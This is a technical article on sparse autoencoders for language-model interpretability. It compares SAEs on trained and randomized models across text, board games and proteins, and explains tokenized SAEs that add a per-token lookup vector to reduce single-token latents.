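Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against the automated score for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the randomized versions, latents that fire on more tokens tend to have worse explanations. This trend is weaker in the trained model, and only the trained model has latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fire on many different tokens and still fit a short explanation. Their absence is a little surprising in the randomized version that keeps the trained embeddings, because related words start out with similar vectors there and a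 latent could easily respond to a whole group of them. But the study sampled only 100 latents per SAE, so it could have missed rare cases.

A latent can have high entropy without being abstract. The noise control, in which a token gets a new random vector each time it appears, has consistently high entropy because its latents fire on tokens with nothing in common. Some latents in the trained model also look more scattered than abstract. In three example passages, a latent from layer 12 fires on eight different tokens, including "in", "path", "expand" and "user". Llama's explanation of this latent lists hyphens, commas, prepositions and several other things.

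Low entropy doesn't show that a latent ignores context either. A latent in layer 8 of the trained model fires on "Development" in all three of its listed examples, and on "Authority" in one. Its entropy must be low, but "Economic" precedes "Development" in each example, so the latent may represent economic development rather than the word alone. Using only the passages that activate a latent most strongly could also miss other tokens on which it fires weakly.

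Entropy is therefore most useful together with the automated score. High entropy rules out latents for a single token, and a high score rules out most of the noise. A latent for all numerals would still pass both tests, even though the current token is enough to predict when it fires.

### Reconstructing a game board

A more direct approach is to decide in advance what a good dictionary should contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this with two eight-layer transformers that predict moves in board games. The Othello model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model on 16 million games between people. The game records list only the moves, so a model that keeps track of the board has to infer the position from them.

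For chess, Karvonen and colleagues listed 768 possible facts about the board, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has two colours of disc and so 128 facts. They then trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes the latent that best predicts each fact, computes its F1 score, and averages these scores over all the facts.
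- Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time when they fire. It then predicts the boards in another 1,000 games from whichever of these latents fire, and computes the F1 score of each predicted board.

The table gives the best results for each method. The linear probes, unlike the SAEs, learned from the correct answers.

| Test | SAE on random transformer | SAE on trained transformer | Linear probe on trained transformer |
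|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between trained and untrained transformers is very large for reconstruction and smaller for coverage, because a latent can score on coverage without detecting anything. In Othello, discs of a given colour occupy about a quarter of the squares on average, so a latent that fired at every position would get an F1 score of roughly 0.4. That latent could not reach the 95% precision that reconstruction requires.

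A rough calculation suggests that the random Othello model's latents identify little more than the last move. Karvonen and colleagues read the activations at the token just before White moves, which in Othello is Black's previous move. A latent for that token correctly places one black disc. If the board has $n$ discs and the SAE predicts only that one, its precision is 1 and its recall is $1/n$, which gives

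$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times (1/n)}{1 + 1/n} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

This averages about 0.085 over a full game, close to the measured 0.08. In chess notation, the token before White's move belongs to a move number such as "2.", which carries almost no information about the board. The random chess model scored 0.01.

Token latents do badly on this test because a latent for a piece's position has to stay active across tokens that don't mention the piece. A knight on f3, for example, stays there while the players write down other moves. The trained models have latents that track positions in this way, and also more general ones, such as one that fires when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board. But they have token latents too, and Karvonen and colleagues say that many of the latents reflect surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens.

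Part of the contrast with the results of Heap and colleagues may arise because a single token often carries a concept in text but rarely does in chess. The two studies also used different tests. A latent that fires on a particular chess move would probably get a high automated score, even though it carries little information about the rest of the board. A fair comparison would apply both tests to both games and text.

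Recovering the board doesn't prove that a model has learned the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games. This model can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues conclude that the board can be recovered almost perfectly from a model that still relies on memorized sequences. The model trained on random games did not have this problem, so the concern applies less to the Othello results above than to the chess model, which learned from human games. It doesn't weaken the comparison with random weights, because a model that memorizes sequences has still learned them in training.

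### Amino acids and protein structure

The contrast is even clearer in protein language models, where SAEs trained on a randomized model find many token latents but none for anything more complex. These models read a protein as a sequence of amino acids, each of which is a token. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a copy of the model in which they had shuffled the values within each weight matrix.

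They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled binding sites, structural regions and other parts of proteins. A latent matched a concept if its F1 score for that concept exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. In the trained model, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. In the shuffled model, no latents matched a concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with individual amino acids.

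Simon and Zou adjusted the F1 score because some concepts cover long stretches of a protein. One latent fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires elsewhere in the test set, but by the usual definition its recall is 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02. They counted a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere in it, which raises this latent's recall and F1 to 1.

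Under this rule, a token latent for a common amino acid can have high recall, because it fires somewhere in almost any long domain, but its precision would still be poor. If a type of domain covers 2% of all positions and the amino acid is no more common there than elsewhere, about 2% of the latent's firings fall inside it. Even with perfect recall, its F1 score is only about 0.04.

The trained model got somewhat more tuning, with 20 SAEs per layer to choose from against six for the shuffled one, but that could hardly explain a difference between thousands of matches and none. A more serious limitation is that ESM-2-8M is tiny, and Heap and colleagues found that random Pythia models resembled trained ones more as size increased. The shuffled version of a much larger protein model might therefore produce some matches, although latents that only track amino acids presumably still couldn't match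 complex structures.

The same study shows that latents with similar entropy can affect the model's predictions differently. Collagen has glycine at every third position. Three latents in the trained model fire on glycine in such repeats, and three others fire on glycine in general. All six respond mainly to one token, so they should all have low entropy. When Simon and Zou amplified the collagen latents at one glycine, the model also became more likely to predict glycine at a hidden position three places later. Amplifying the general glycine latents affected only the position where they were amplified.

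### Labelled text

In an appendix to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used text labelled by topic, language or sentiment to compare SAEs trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same layer of the untrained model. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on 100 million tokens.

The trained model did much better on sparse probing, which tests how well individual latents identify a label. The random model's latents did about as well as individual dimensions of the residual stream, or worse. Some of the difference comes from the transformers themselves, since classifiers with access to the residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

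The random model probably scores as high as 84%, despite having learned nothing, because the test averages activations over all the tokens in a text. Averaging turns token latents into something close to word counts, which are often enough to tell one product review from another or French from English. Sparse probing therefore separates trained from random models less clearly than the board and protein tests do, because the current token helps little in those tests.

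Spurious correlation removal also favoured the trained model. This test begins with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so that it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. One then deletes a few latents associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced data:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

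Here $A$ is accuracy, and the ideal is a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ideal is 0.90, the score is 0.5.

On a related test, targeted probe perturbation, the random model scored higher. This test deletes the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and an SAE scores higher if accuracy falls for that class but not for others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against using the test to compare the two models because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But a lower starting point leaves less room for accuracy to fall, so it doesn't obviously explain the higher score. The random model may score higher because token latents are unusually easy to separate. Deleting a latent for "dental" would hurt the classifier for dentists but hardly affect the one for filmmakers.

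The automated interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest they found a gap partly because they used detection, while Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing. That can't be the whole reason, since Heap and colleagues also got similar curves with detection. Sample size may matter too, because SAEBench normally scores 1,000 latents per SAE, ten times as many as Heap and colleagues did, so it can pick up smaller differences.

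They also replaced loss recovered, which is meaningless for a random model, with a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the model's predictions with its own original predictions instead of with the text:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{zero}} - D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_{\text{zero}}}$$

$D_{\text{zero}}$ is the divergence after replacing the activations with zeros, and $D_{\text{SAE}}$ is the divergence after replacing them with reconstructions. The score is meaningful even when the original predictions are bad. It was much higher for the trained model, but this is hard to interpret as a difference in the latents, because a random model's predictions contain little for a good reconstruction to preserve.

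### Sparse connections between latents

All of these measurements concern what latents respond to or which labels they help predict. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, instead looked at the computation between two sets of latents. They trained one SAE on the input to a feed-forward sublayer and another on its output, then asked how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent. The answer is a table of derivatives called the Jacobian:

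$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\, s^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial\, s^{\text{in}}_j}$$

If $J_{ij}$ is 0.4, a small increase in input latent $j$ raises output latent $i$ by 0.4 times as much, and if it is zero, $i$ doesn't change. In a sparse Jacobian, most entries are close to zero, so each output latent depends on only a few input latents and the computation is much easier to follow.

Ordinary SAE training does nothing to encourage this. Farnik and colleagues therefore train both SAEs together and add a penalty on the Jacobian to their reconstruction errors:

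$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert$$

With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But both SAEs use the TopK rule with $k = 32$, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero. Computing only these entries makes the method practical. Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes on a small Pythia model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

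Farnik and colleagues then applied the method to randomized transformers and counted how many of the Jacobian's 1,024 entries exceeded various small thresholds. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M and layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the trained model had substantially fewer entries above these thresholds. Ordinary SAEs also showed this difference, but it was relatively small. Adding the penalty made the Jacobian much sparser in the trained model and had less effect in the randomized one. They show the size of the gap only in graphs and call the finding preliminary.

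Training plausibly matters here because a random layer has not been trained to connect particular concepts, so each input latent tends to affect many output latents a little. A trained layer may have learned specific connections that a suitable pair of dictionaries can isolate. The automated scores for these SAEs were very similar to those for ordinary ones, so they did not reflect this improvement either.

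A derivative describes only small changes, but Farnik and colleagues tested larger ones by subtracting 1 from an input latent, whose typical value was 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% had a linear relationship, which the derivative describes fully.

Another possibility is that the entries might be smaller without being sparser. Suppose four entries all equal 1. Shrinking each to 0.25 reduces their sum from 4 to 1, and so does keeping one entry at 1 and setting the others to zero. Only the second change makes the Jacobian sparser, and it leaves the largest entry intact. Farnik and colleagues compared measures that give different weight to large entries and found that their penalty mostly had the second effect. But they checked only the penalty's effect this way. Their comparison of trained and random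 transformers still relies on fixed thresholds, so the overall scale of the entries could account for part of the difference.

A sparse Jacobian also doesn't require abstract latents. One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M links an input latent and an output latent that both fire on tokens such as "didn", "couldn" and "isn", just before "'t". Either latent could look like a detector for a few tokens, but the output latent depends strongly on the input latent. A random layer could contain a similar pair, so the evidence of learning is the small number of other strong connections, not this connection alone.

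### What each measurement requires

The measurements differ in how much one has to know about the text or the model:

| Measurement | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token-distribution entropy | Text and the latents' activations | Noise also scores high |
| Board coverage and reconstruction | The true board after each move | Works only for games |
| Protein concepts | Labels from experts | Misses patterns that nobody has labelled |
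| Sparse probing and related tests | Labelled text | Word counts can reveal many labels |
| Jacobian sparsity | The layer's weights and two SAEs | Covers one feed-forward sublayer at a time |

Entropy is the easiest measurement to add to an existing study because it uses passages that researchers already collect for automated interpretability. It mainly shows whether a latent responds to one token or many. Tests with known answers provide better evidence of learning, as long as the current token doesn't reveal the answer. They can also provide evidence about individual latents. The shuffled protein model produced no matches, so a latent that matches a binding site very probably depends on what the model learned. A latent that matches only an amino acid may still depend on learning, because a trained model may have learned to use it.

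Jacobian sparsity needs no labels and comes closest to measuring what the model does with its latents. But it covers only one sublayer, which processes each position separately. It can't show how attention brings in context from earlier tokens, or whether the output latents affect the model's predictions.

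## What happens when every token gets its own lookup vector?

An ordinary SAE has to recover the current token from the activation, even though the researcher training it already knows the token. Dooms and Wilhelm built that knowledge into what they call a tokenized SAE. It has a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, and it adds the current token's vector to each reconstruction.

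If token latents exist because they are an easy way to lower reconstruction error, the table should make most of them unnecessary and leave the latents free to represent whatever the token doesn't explain. So the method tests that explanation and is also a possible remedy.

### One extra term

With the ReLU activation function, a tokenized SAE computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

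$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of latent activations (called $z$ earlier), $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the learned offset (called $b_{\text{pre}}$ earlier), and $t$ is the current token. The first equation is the same as in an ordinary SAE. The second has one new term, the table's row for $t$. This row is always added at the same strength, so "bank" gets the same vector every time it appears.

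Finding which latents fire doesn't require the table, because the encoder doesn't use it. Training and reconstruction do need it, so the training code has to store each activation with its token, whereas SAE code usually discards the tokens when it shuffles the activations.

An invented example with two dimensions shows what the table saves. Suppose "bank" contributes (2, 0) to the activation in any text, and a financial passage adds (0, 1). In a financial passage, the activation for "bank" is then (2, 1). An ordinary SAE with a latent for "bank" and a latent for finance needs both of them:

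$$(2, 1) = 2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1)$$

In a tokenized SAE, the table supplies (2, 0), and the finance latent does the rest:

$$(2, 1) = \underbrace{(2, 0)}_{\text{table}} + 1 \times (0, 1)$$

Elsewhere, the activation for "bank" is just (2, 0). The ordinary SAE still needs one latent there, and the tokenized SAE needs none.

The difference matters most when few latents can fire. If only one can, the ordinary SAE keeps its "bank" latent, the stronger of the two, and loses the information about finance. It could instead learn a latent along (2, 1) for "bank" in financial text, but then it would need another for "rates" in financial text, and another for every other word. The tokenized SAE can use the same finance latent for all these words.

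### Starting values and learning rates

The table works much better with sensible initial values. Dooms and Wilhelm initialize each row with the token component, which they compute with the start-of-text marker included because models can behave strangely without one. A token's average activation over a large text is another possible starting point, but they didn't compare the two carefully.

Starting the table at the full token component would cause a problem, however. Researchers often start an SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder, so that the untrained SAE already roughly copies its input. If the table also supplied the whole token component, the reconstruction would include the token twice. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore divide the work with a balance parameter $\alpha$:

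$$W_{\text{lookup}}(t) = \alpha\,x_{\text{tok}}(t), \qquad W_{\text{enc}} = (1 - \alpha)\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

where $x_{\text{tok}}(t)$ is the token component of $t$. A value of 0.5 worked well in all their experiments, and every value they tried beat an ordinary SAE.

During training, the table can drift away from this starting balance. They track it with

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{W_{\text{lookup}}(t) \cdot x_{\text{tok}}(t)}{\lVert x_{\text{tok}}(t) \rVert^2}$$

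averaged over tokens. If a row is still exactly half the token component, $\hat{\alpha}$ is 0.5. It ended at about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and 0.5 in the later ones, and between 0.4 and 0.45 in Pythia-1.4B. But training doesn't reliably find the best balance by itself. For example, a run that starts at 0 may end at 0.3, while a run that starts at 0.3 rises to 0.5 and reaches a lower loss.

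$\hat{\alpha}$ stays below 1 even though the table is supposed to take over the token's contribution. This is probably partly because an isolated token's activation also contains what all activations share, which the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ already supplies. The latents may also still reconstruct some of the token. The rows do keep their direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.91 to the token components after training.

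The table also needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE. With the TopK rule, each position activates $k$ latents but uses only one row of the table, so Dooms and Wilhelm reason that a latent gets about $k$ times as many updates as a row. They suggest multiplying the table's learning rate by $k$, but found that even higher rates worked better. They used 0.01 for the table and 0.0001 for everything else.

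Their estimate leaves out the size of the table, which has about four times as many rows as their SAEs for GPT-2 have latents. They train on batches of 4,096 positions. With 12,288 latents and $k = 30$, the average latent fires 10 times per batch, while the average token appears once every 12 batches. The ratio is about 120, close to the factor of 100 that they use. This may be a coincidence, because their training algorithm, Adam, already adapts the step size for each weight. The table's updates are also more uneven than these averages suggest, since "the" appears in every batch and a rare token may be absent for thousands. A separate learning rate for each row, based on how common its token is, might help, but they didn't try it.

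### Reconstruction and training speed

Dooms and Wilhelm compared several kinds of SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each trained on about 300 million tokens with an expansion factor of 16. The tokenized SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. The advantage was clearest when very few latents were active, which would be expected if the lookup table provides a reasonable reconstruction before any latent fires.

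This comparison doesn't count the lookup vector as an active latent. Counting it makes little difference at normal sparsity, because going from 40 latents to 30 plus the lookup vector still saves 22.5%. But going from four latents to three plus the lookup vector saves nothing.

They also trained ordinary and tokenized TopK SAEs on layers 5 to 11. The tokenized SAEs reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster at every layer, and the speed-up grew with depth. Looking up a row adds only 3–5% to the time for each training step, so most of the speed-up remains when measured in actual training time. A competitive SAE took minutes to train on consumer hardware.

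Some of the speed-up may come from the starting values alone. The table begins with information about 50,257 tokens, while the ordinary SAE has to learn its directions from scratch. One could test this by initializing an ordinary SAE's 12,288 latents with the directions of the most common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm don't report such a test, so it's unclear how much of the speed-up requires a table.

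For a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, they report added cross-entropy, which measures how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations:

$$\text{CE}_{\text{added}} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{patched}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

CE is the model's prediction loss, with ("patched") or without ("clean") the replacement. If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3, the added cross-entropy is 0.1. All the SAEs in this table use $k = 50$:

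| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary TopK SAE | Tokenized TopK SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The lookup table helps at all three layers, but its relative benefit halves between layer 12 and layer 20. That fits the view that token identity matters less in deeper layers. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, which favours the method that learns faster. Dooms and Wilhelm found no sign that the ordinary SAEs were catching up, but a much longer run might narrow the gap.

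Lower added cross-entropy shows that the new reconstructions preserve more of what the model uses. The improvement could come from a more accurate token part, from latents that are now available to reconstruct context, or from both. One could separate these effects by switching off every latent and measuring how much of the model's performance the lookup table preserves alone.

It is uncertain how useful a table would be in much larger models. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* found that latents for a single word become much rarer as models grow, which would leave fewer for a table to replace. It also found about 46 times as many of these latents at layer 0 in one collection of SAEs as in another, although the models were similar in size, so a table may help some kinds of SAE more than others. Dooms and Wilhelm respond to doubts about scale by noting that the token remains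 prominent even in the later layers of Gemma 2B, but that is also a fairly small model.

### Fewer token latents

The lookup table did remove most token latents. Dooms and Wilhelm ran each token through GPT-2 small by itself, as they did in their census of RES-JB. In each tokenized SAE from the layer 8 comparison, fewer than 5% of latents activated on even one of these single-token inputs.

This result isn't directly comparable to the 76% in RES-JB, because that figure included even the weakest activations, while the later test seems to have counted only strong ones. Dead latents also lower the percentage. If 30% of a dictionary is dead, 5% of all latents is about 7% of the live ones.

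A better comparison is between a tokenized SAE and an ordinary SAE trained the same way. For each latent, Dooms and Wilhelm found the isolated token whose activation was most similar to the latent's encoder direction. These similarities were much lower in the tokenized SAE. They show this only in a plot, but the difference can't come from the choice of an activation threshold.

They also rated 20 latents from each of five SAEs by hand for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. The complexity scale runs from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantic content), and the consistency scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern without exceptions).

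| SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard ReLU, tokenized | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK, tokenized | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Dooms and Wilhelm call these results preliminary because of the small sample. If scores within an SAE have a standard deviation of about one point, an average over 20 latents has a standard error of about 0.2. The two increases in complexity, 1.8 and 1.3 points, are too large to be sampling noise. The differences in consistency are less certain.

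RES-JB has no lookup table, yet it scored 2.5 for complexity, only 0.5 below the best tokenized SAE and well above the two ordinary SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained themselves. It has twice as many latents as theirs and was trained differently. The table may therefore have helped so much partly because their ordinary SAEs had unusually many token latents. The standard ReLU SAE averaged only 1.1, so almost all of its latents must have been token latents.

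### Dead latents and failed tables

The tokenized SAEs had more dead latents than ordinary TopK SAEs, ranging from slightly more to twice as many. In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, between 10% and 50% of their latents were dead, with the share falling in deeper layers. At the worst layer, about 6,000 of the 12,288 latents were dead, which wastes much of the capacity that the table was meant to free.

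Dooms and Wilhelm didn't find the cause. They suggest adding a loss term from Gao and colleagues that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the other latents leave. If it worked, the results might improve further.

Dead latents are easy to recognize in these SAEs. Each latent's encoder and decoder start out pointing in the same direction, and they should stay aligned if the latent never fires. The latents whose encoder and decoder still had a cosine similarity of around 0.9 after training were nearly the same ones that never activated above 3.

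A programming error kept the tokenized version of the standard ReLU SAE from learning its lookup table, which stayed at its starting values. If this is the same SAE that Dooms and Wilhelm rated by hand, even a fixed table raised complexity from 1.1 to 2.9. They said in the comments on their forum post that the SAEs they uploaded from their sparsity comparison also have fixed tables, set to twice the token component. The paper mentions the error for only one variant. If the published curves come from the uploaded SAEs, they may understate what a learned table can do.

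The table also takes up a lot of memory. For GPT-2 small it holds 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 39 million numbers, compared with 19 million in the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 12,288 latents. Adding the table therefore triples the total size of that SAE, and would double the size of one as large as RES-JB. Llama-3.1-8B would need a table of 525 million numbers, although its SAEs are also much larger. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping vectors for only the most common tokens, perhaps half of the vocabulary, but haven't tested how much this would hurt performance.

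### Would a larger dictionary do as well?

The tokenized SAE may do better because its lookup table gives it 50,257 more vectors to build reconstructions from, whether or not those vectors belong to tokens.

Logan Riggs, a co-author of an early paper on SAEs for language models, proposed a fairer comparison in an exchange in *All of tdooms's Comments + Replies*, Dooms's comment history on the forum LessWrong. An ordinary SAE would have about 56,000 latents and $k = 30$. A tokenized SAE would have about 6,000 latents plus the 50,257 lookup vectors, with $k = 29$ because the lookup vector acts as a thirtieth active latent. Both would train on 300 million tokens.

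In Riggs's view, if the tokenized SAE outperformed an ordinary SAE, that would be a solid argument for using it. If the two performed equally well, the tokenized SAE would still be preferable, because it trains faster and 50,000 of its vectors need no interpretation. If it did worse, the lookup table would be a poor constraint, possibly because an ordinary SAE benefits more from being able to share one latent among several tokens or use several latents for one token.

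Dooms found that at $k = 30$, a tokenized SAE with an expansion factor of 8 reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one with a factor of 64. But these SAEs had trained on only 130 million tokens, and the larger one was improving slightly faster when training stopped.

The tokenized SAE had 6,144 latents and 50,257 lookup vectors. That total of 56,401 is only 15% more than the ordinary SAE's 49,152 latents, and because a lookup vector has no encoder row, the tokenized SAE had about a third fewer weights overall. The main thing missing is the longer training. Dooms called Riggs's proposal completely fair and promised to look into a full run, but the February 2025 version of the paper doesn't include one.

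A latent can fire weakly or strongly, while a lookup vector is either fully present or absent. This makes 50,257 lookup vectors less flexible than the same number of latents, so a tie in Riggs's comparison would be a fairly good result for the lookup table.

Another objection is that a large enough SAE has enough latents to use some on individual tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm answered in 2024 that most researchers were still using about 25,000 latents. That answer is weaker now, since Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama-3-8B. But a larger dictionary doesn't remove the sparsity constraint. If the "bank" latent has to fire on every "bank", it takes up one of the $k$ latents that can be active on that token, however many latents the SAE has.

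### What the encoder still sees

The table changes the reconstruction, but the encoder still receives the whole activation, including the part that comes from the token. A tokenized SAE can therefore still learn a latent for "bank", although it gains much less from doing so.

This arrangement also means that the encoder takes $x$ as input, even though the latents only have to reconstruct what is left after subtracting the lookup vector. In the two-dimensional example this is easy, because the finance latent can depend only on the second number. Suppose we add two more words, "mortgage", which contributes (1, 1), and "claims", which contributes (−1, 0), with a financial passage still adding (0, 1) to each.

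| Word | Lookup vector | Activation outside finance | Activation in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| "mortgage" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| "claims" | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The finance latent should have an activation of 1 in the last column and 0 in the one before it. If it just copies the second number, it is wrong for "mortgage" in both columns, giving 1 outside finance and 2 in finance. No other weights work either, because the only way to get exactly 1 for all three words in financial text is to output 1 for every input, which is wrong outside finance. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the encoder can separate the cases much more easily, but the task is still harder than it needs to be.

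A commenter on the forum post suggested subtracting the lookup vector first:

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\left(x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{lookup}}(t)\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The reconstruction stays the same. In the example, the encoder would now receive (0, 0) outside finance and (0, 1) in finance for every word, and reading the second number would always give the right answer.

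Dooms and Wilhelm hadn't tried this, because they thought the encoder might predict its latents better from the full activation. In some earlier SAEs, however, they had removed the token directions from the encoder completely, and had a problem with a latent for "Golden Gate Bridge". Such a latent normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the rest of the name comes before or the context suggests the bridge. Without the token directions, latents like this tended not to fire directly on those words, which made them harder to interpret.

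The "river bank" latent from earlier, which depends on both token and context, shows how this can happen. Its threshold was 1.5, and "bank" and a preceding "river" each contributed 1. Without the token's contribution, the total is only 1 and the latent never fires. Training could lower the threshold to 0.5, but the latent would then also fire on other words after "river", if "river" affects their activations in the same way.

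That isn't conclusive evidence against subtraction. Removing a direction deletes everything along it, including anything the context has added, whereas subtracting a fixed vector leaves those additions in place. The two methods could behave quite differently, and comparing them directly would be quick with SAEs that train in minutes.

### Token vectors in circuit analysis

Circuit analysis traces how parts of a model work together to produce a particular output. Researchers often use SAE latents as the parts, so they first have to work out what each latent responds to. Lookup vectors don't require this step, because each one is present exactly when its token is.

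Suppose we want to know what makes a latent fire in a later layer. If $w$ is that latent's encoder row, the direct contribution from an earlier layer's lookup vector is

$$w \cdot W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

This ignores what the layers in between do to the vector. If "9" contributes 0.8 and almost every other token contributes nothing, the later latent seems to depend on that token. Dooms and Wilhelm had heard that latents in circuits are often disappointing, such as one that simply responds to "Mary" in a task about who receives an object. A lookup table would separate such cases from the start.

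Riggs also warned about tokens with similar lookup vectors. If all numerals had the same vector, a later latent that reads from "9" would read just as strongly from "7", so it should be interpreted as detecting numbers in general. Researchers therefore have to compute the contribution for every token before interpreting any of them. In the tables that Dooms and Wilhelm trained, the typical vector had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its nearest neighbour, which was often a variant of the same word, such as "The" with and without a space before it.

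The lookup vector for "mortgage" can absorb the finance direction, just as a "mortgage" latent could. A later latent that detects finance could then respond to the finance component of this vector. Its dependence on the lookup vector would show where the information came from, but not which part of the vector the latent uses.

The absence of such a dependence is also hard to interpret. The encoder still has access to the token, so ordinary latents can carry some information about it too. A later latent might depend on the token through them, even if the table's direct contribution is zero.

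Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to n-grams, so that a phrase like "due to" would get its own vector. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion bigrams, so the table could cover only common ones. They also propose using the latents of an SAE from an earlier layer in place of tokens. Researchers could then follow a latent's representation from layer to layer without matching up separate dictionaries.

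### Latents with token names

A more recent method ties the dictionary to the vocabulary in the opposite way. The lookup table fixes when each vector appears and learns its direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, instead pull each latent's direction towards a token embedding and let the encoder learn when it fires. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v}\cos(d_i, w_v)$$

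where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the reconstruction error, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $w_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Each latent takes the name of its nearest token, which can change during training. They use as many latents as the vocabulary has tokens, with $k = 32$.

In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 small, between 89% and 94% of the latents ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to some token's embedding. Reconstruction was about as good as in an ordinary SAE of the same size. When Zhang and colleagues went further and fixed the decoder directions at the embeddings, reconstruction got worse. This isn't evidence against the lookup table, because its vectors can differ from the embeddings and the other latents can still point in any direction.

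The second term applies equally to every latent, so one that rarely fires can move towards an embedding with almost no increase in reconstruction error. This makes the high percentages less surprising. An SAE can work well whether or not its latents point towards token embeddings, so a latent direction close to the embedding of "bank" is weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent banks, and it doesn't show that the latent fires on "bank". The tokenized SAE, by contrast, is built to add the vector for "bank" at every "bank" token, so a latent that still fires only on "bank" is useful only if it reconstructs something the lookup table leaves out.

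## Which latents still need context once the token is accounted for?

Few latents in a tokenized SAE respond to an isolated token, so most of those that ever fire must need context. That context could be the topic of a whole passage or just the previous word. To find out which, researchers have shortened the text, changed what a word means, and inserted or removed the words that usually accompany an idea.

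### The shortest ending that works

For each latent, Dooms and Wilhelm took the passage on which it fires most strongly and ran the model on only the final token, then on the final two, and so on. They recorded the shortest ending that made the latent fire at all and the shortest that brought it to at least 90% of its peak. To exclude dead latents and accidental activations, they used only latents with a peak above 10.

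The two thresholds can disagree about latents that need both a token and its context. Suppose a latent fires when its inputs add up to more than 1.5, "bank" contributes 2, and a full financial passage contributes another 1. On "bank" alone, the activation is 0.5, so by the first threshold it is a token latent. With the full passage, the activation peaks at 1.5, and it reaches 90% of that peak only when the ending includes enough of the passage to contribute 0.85.

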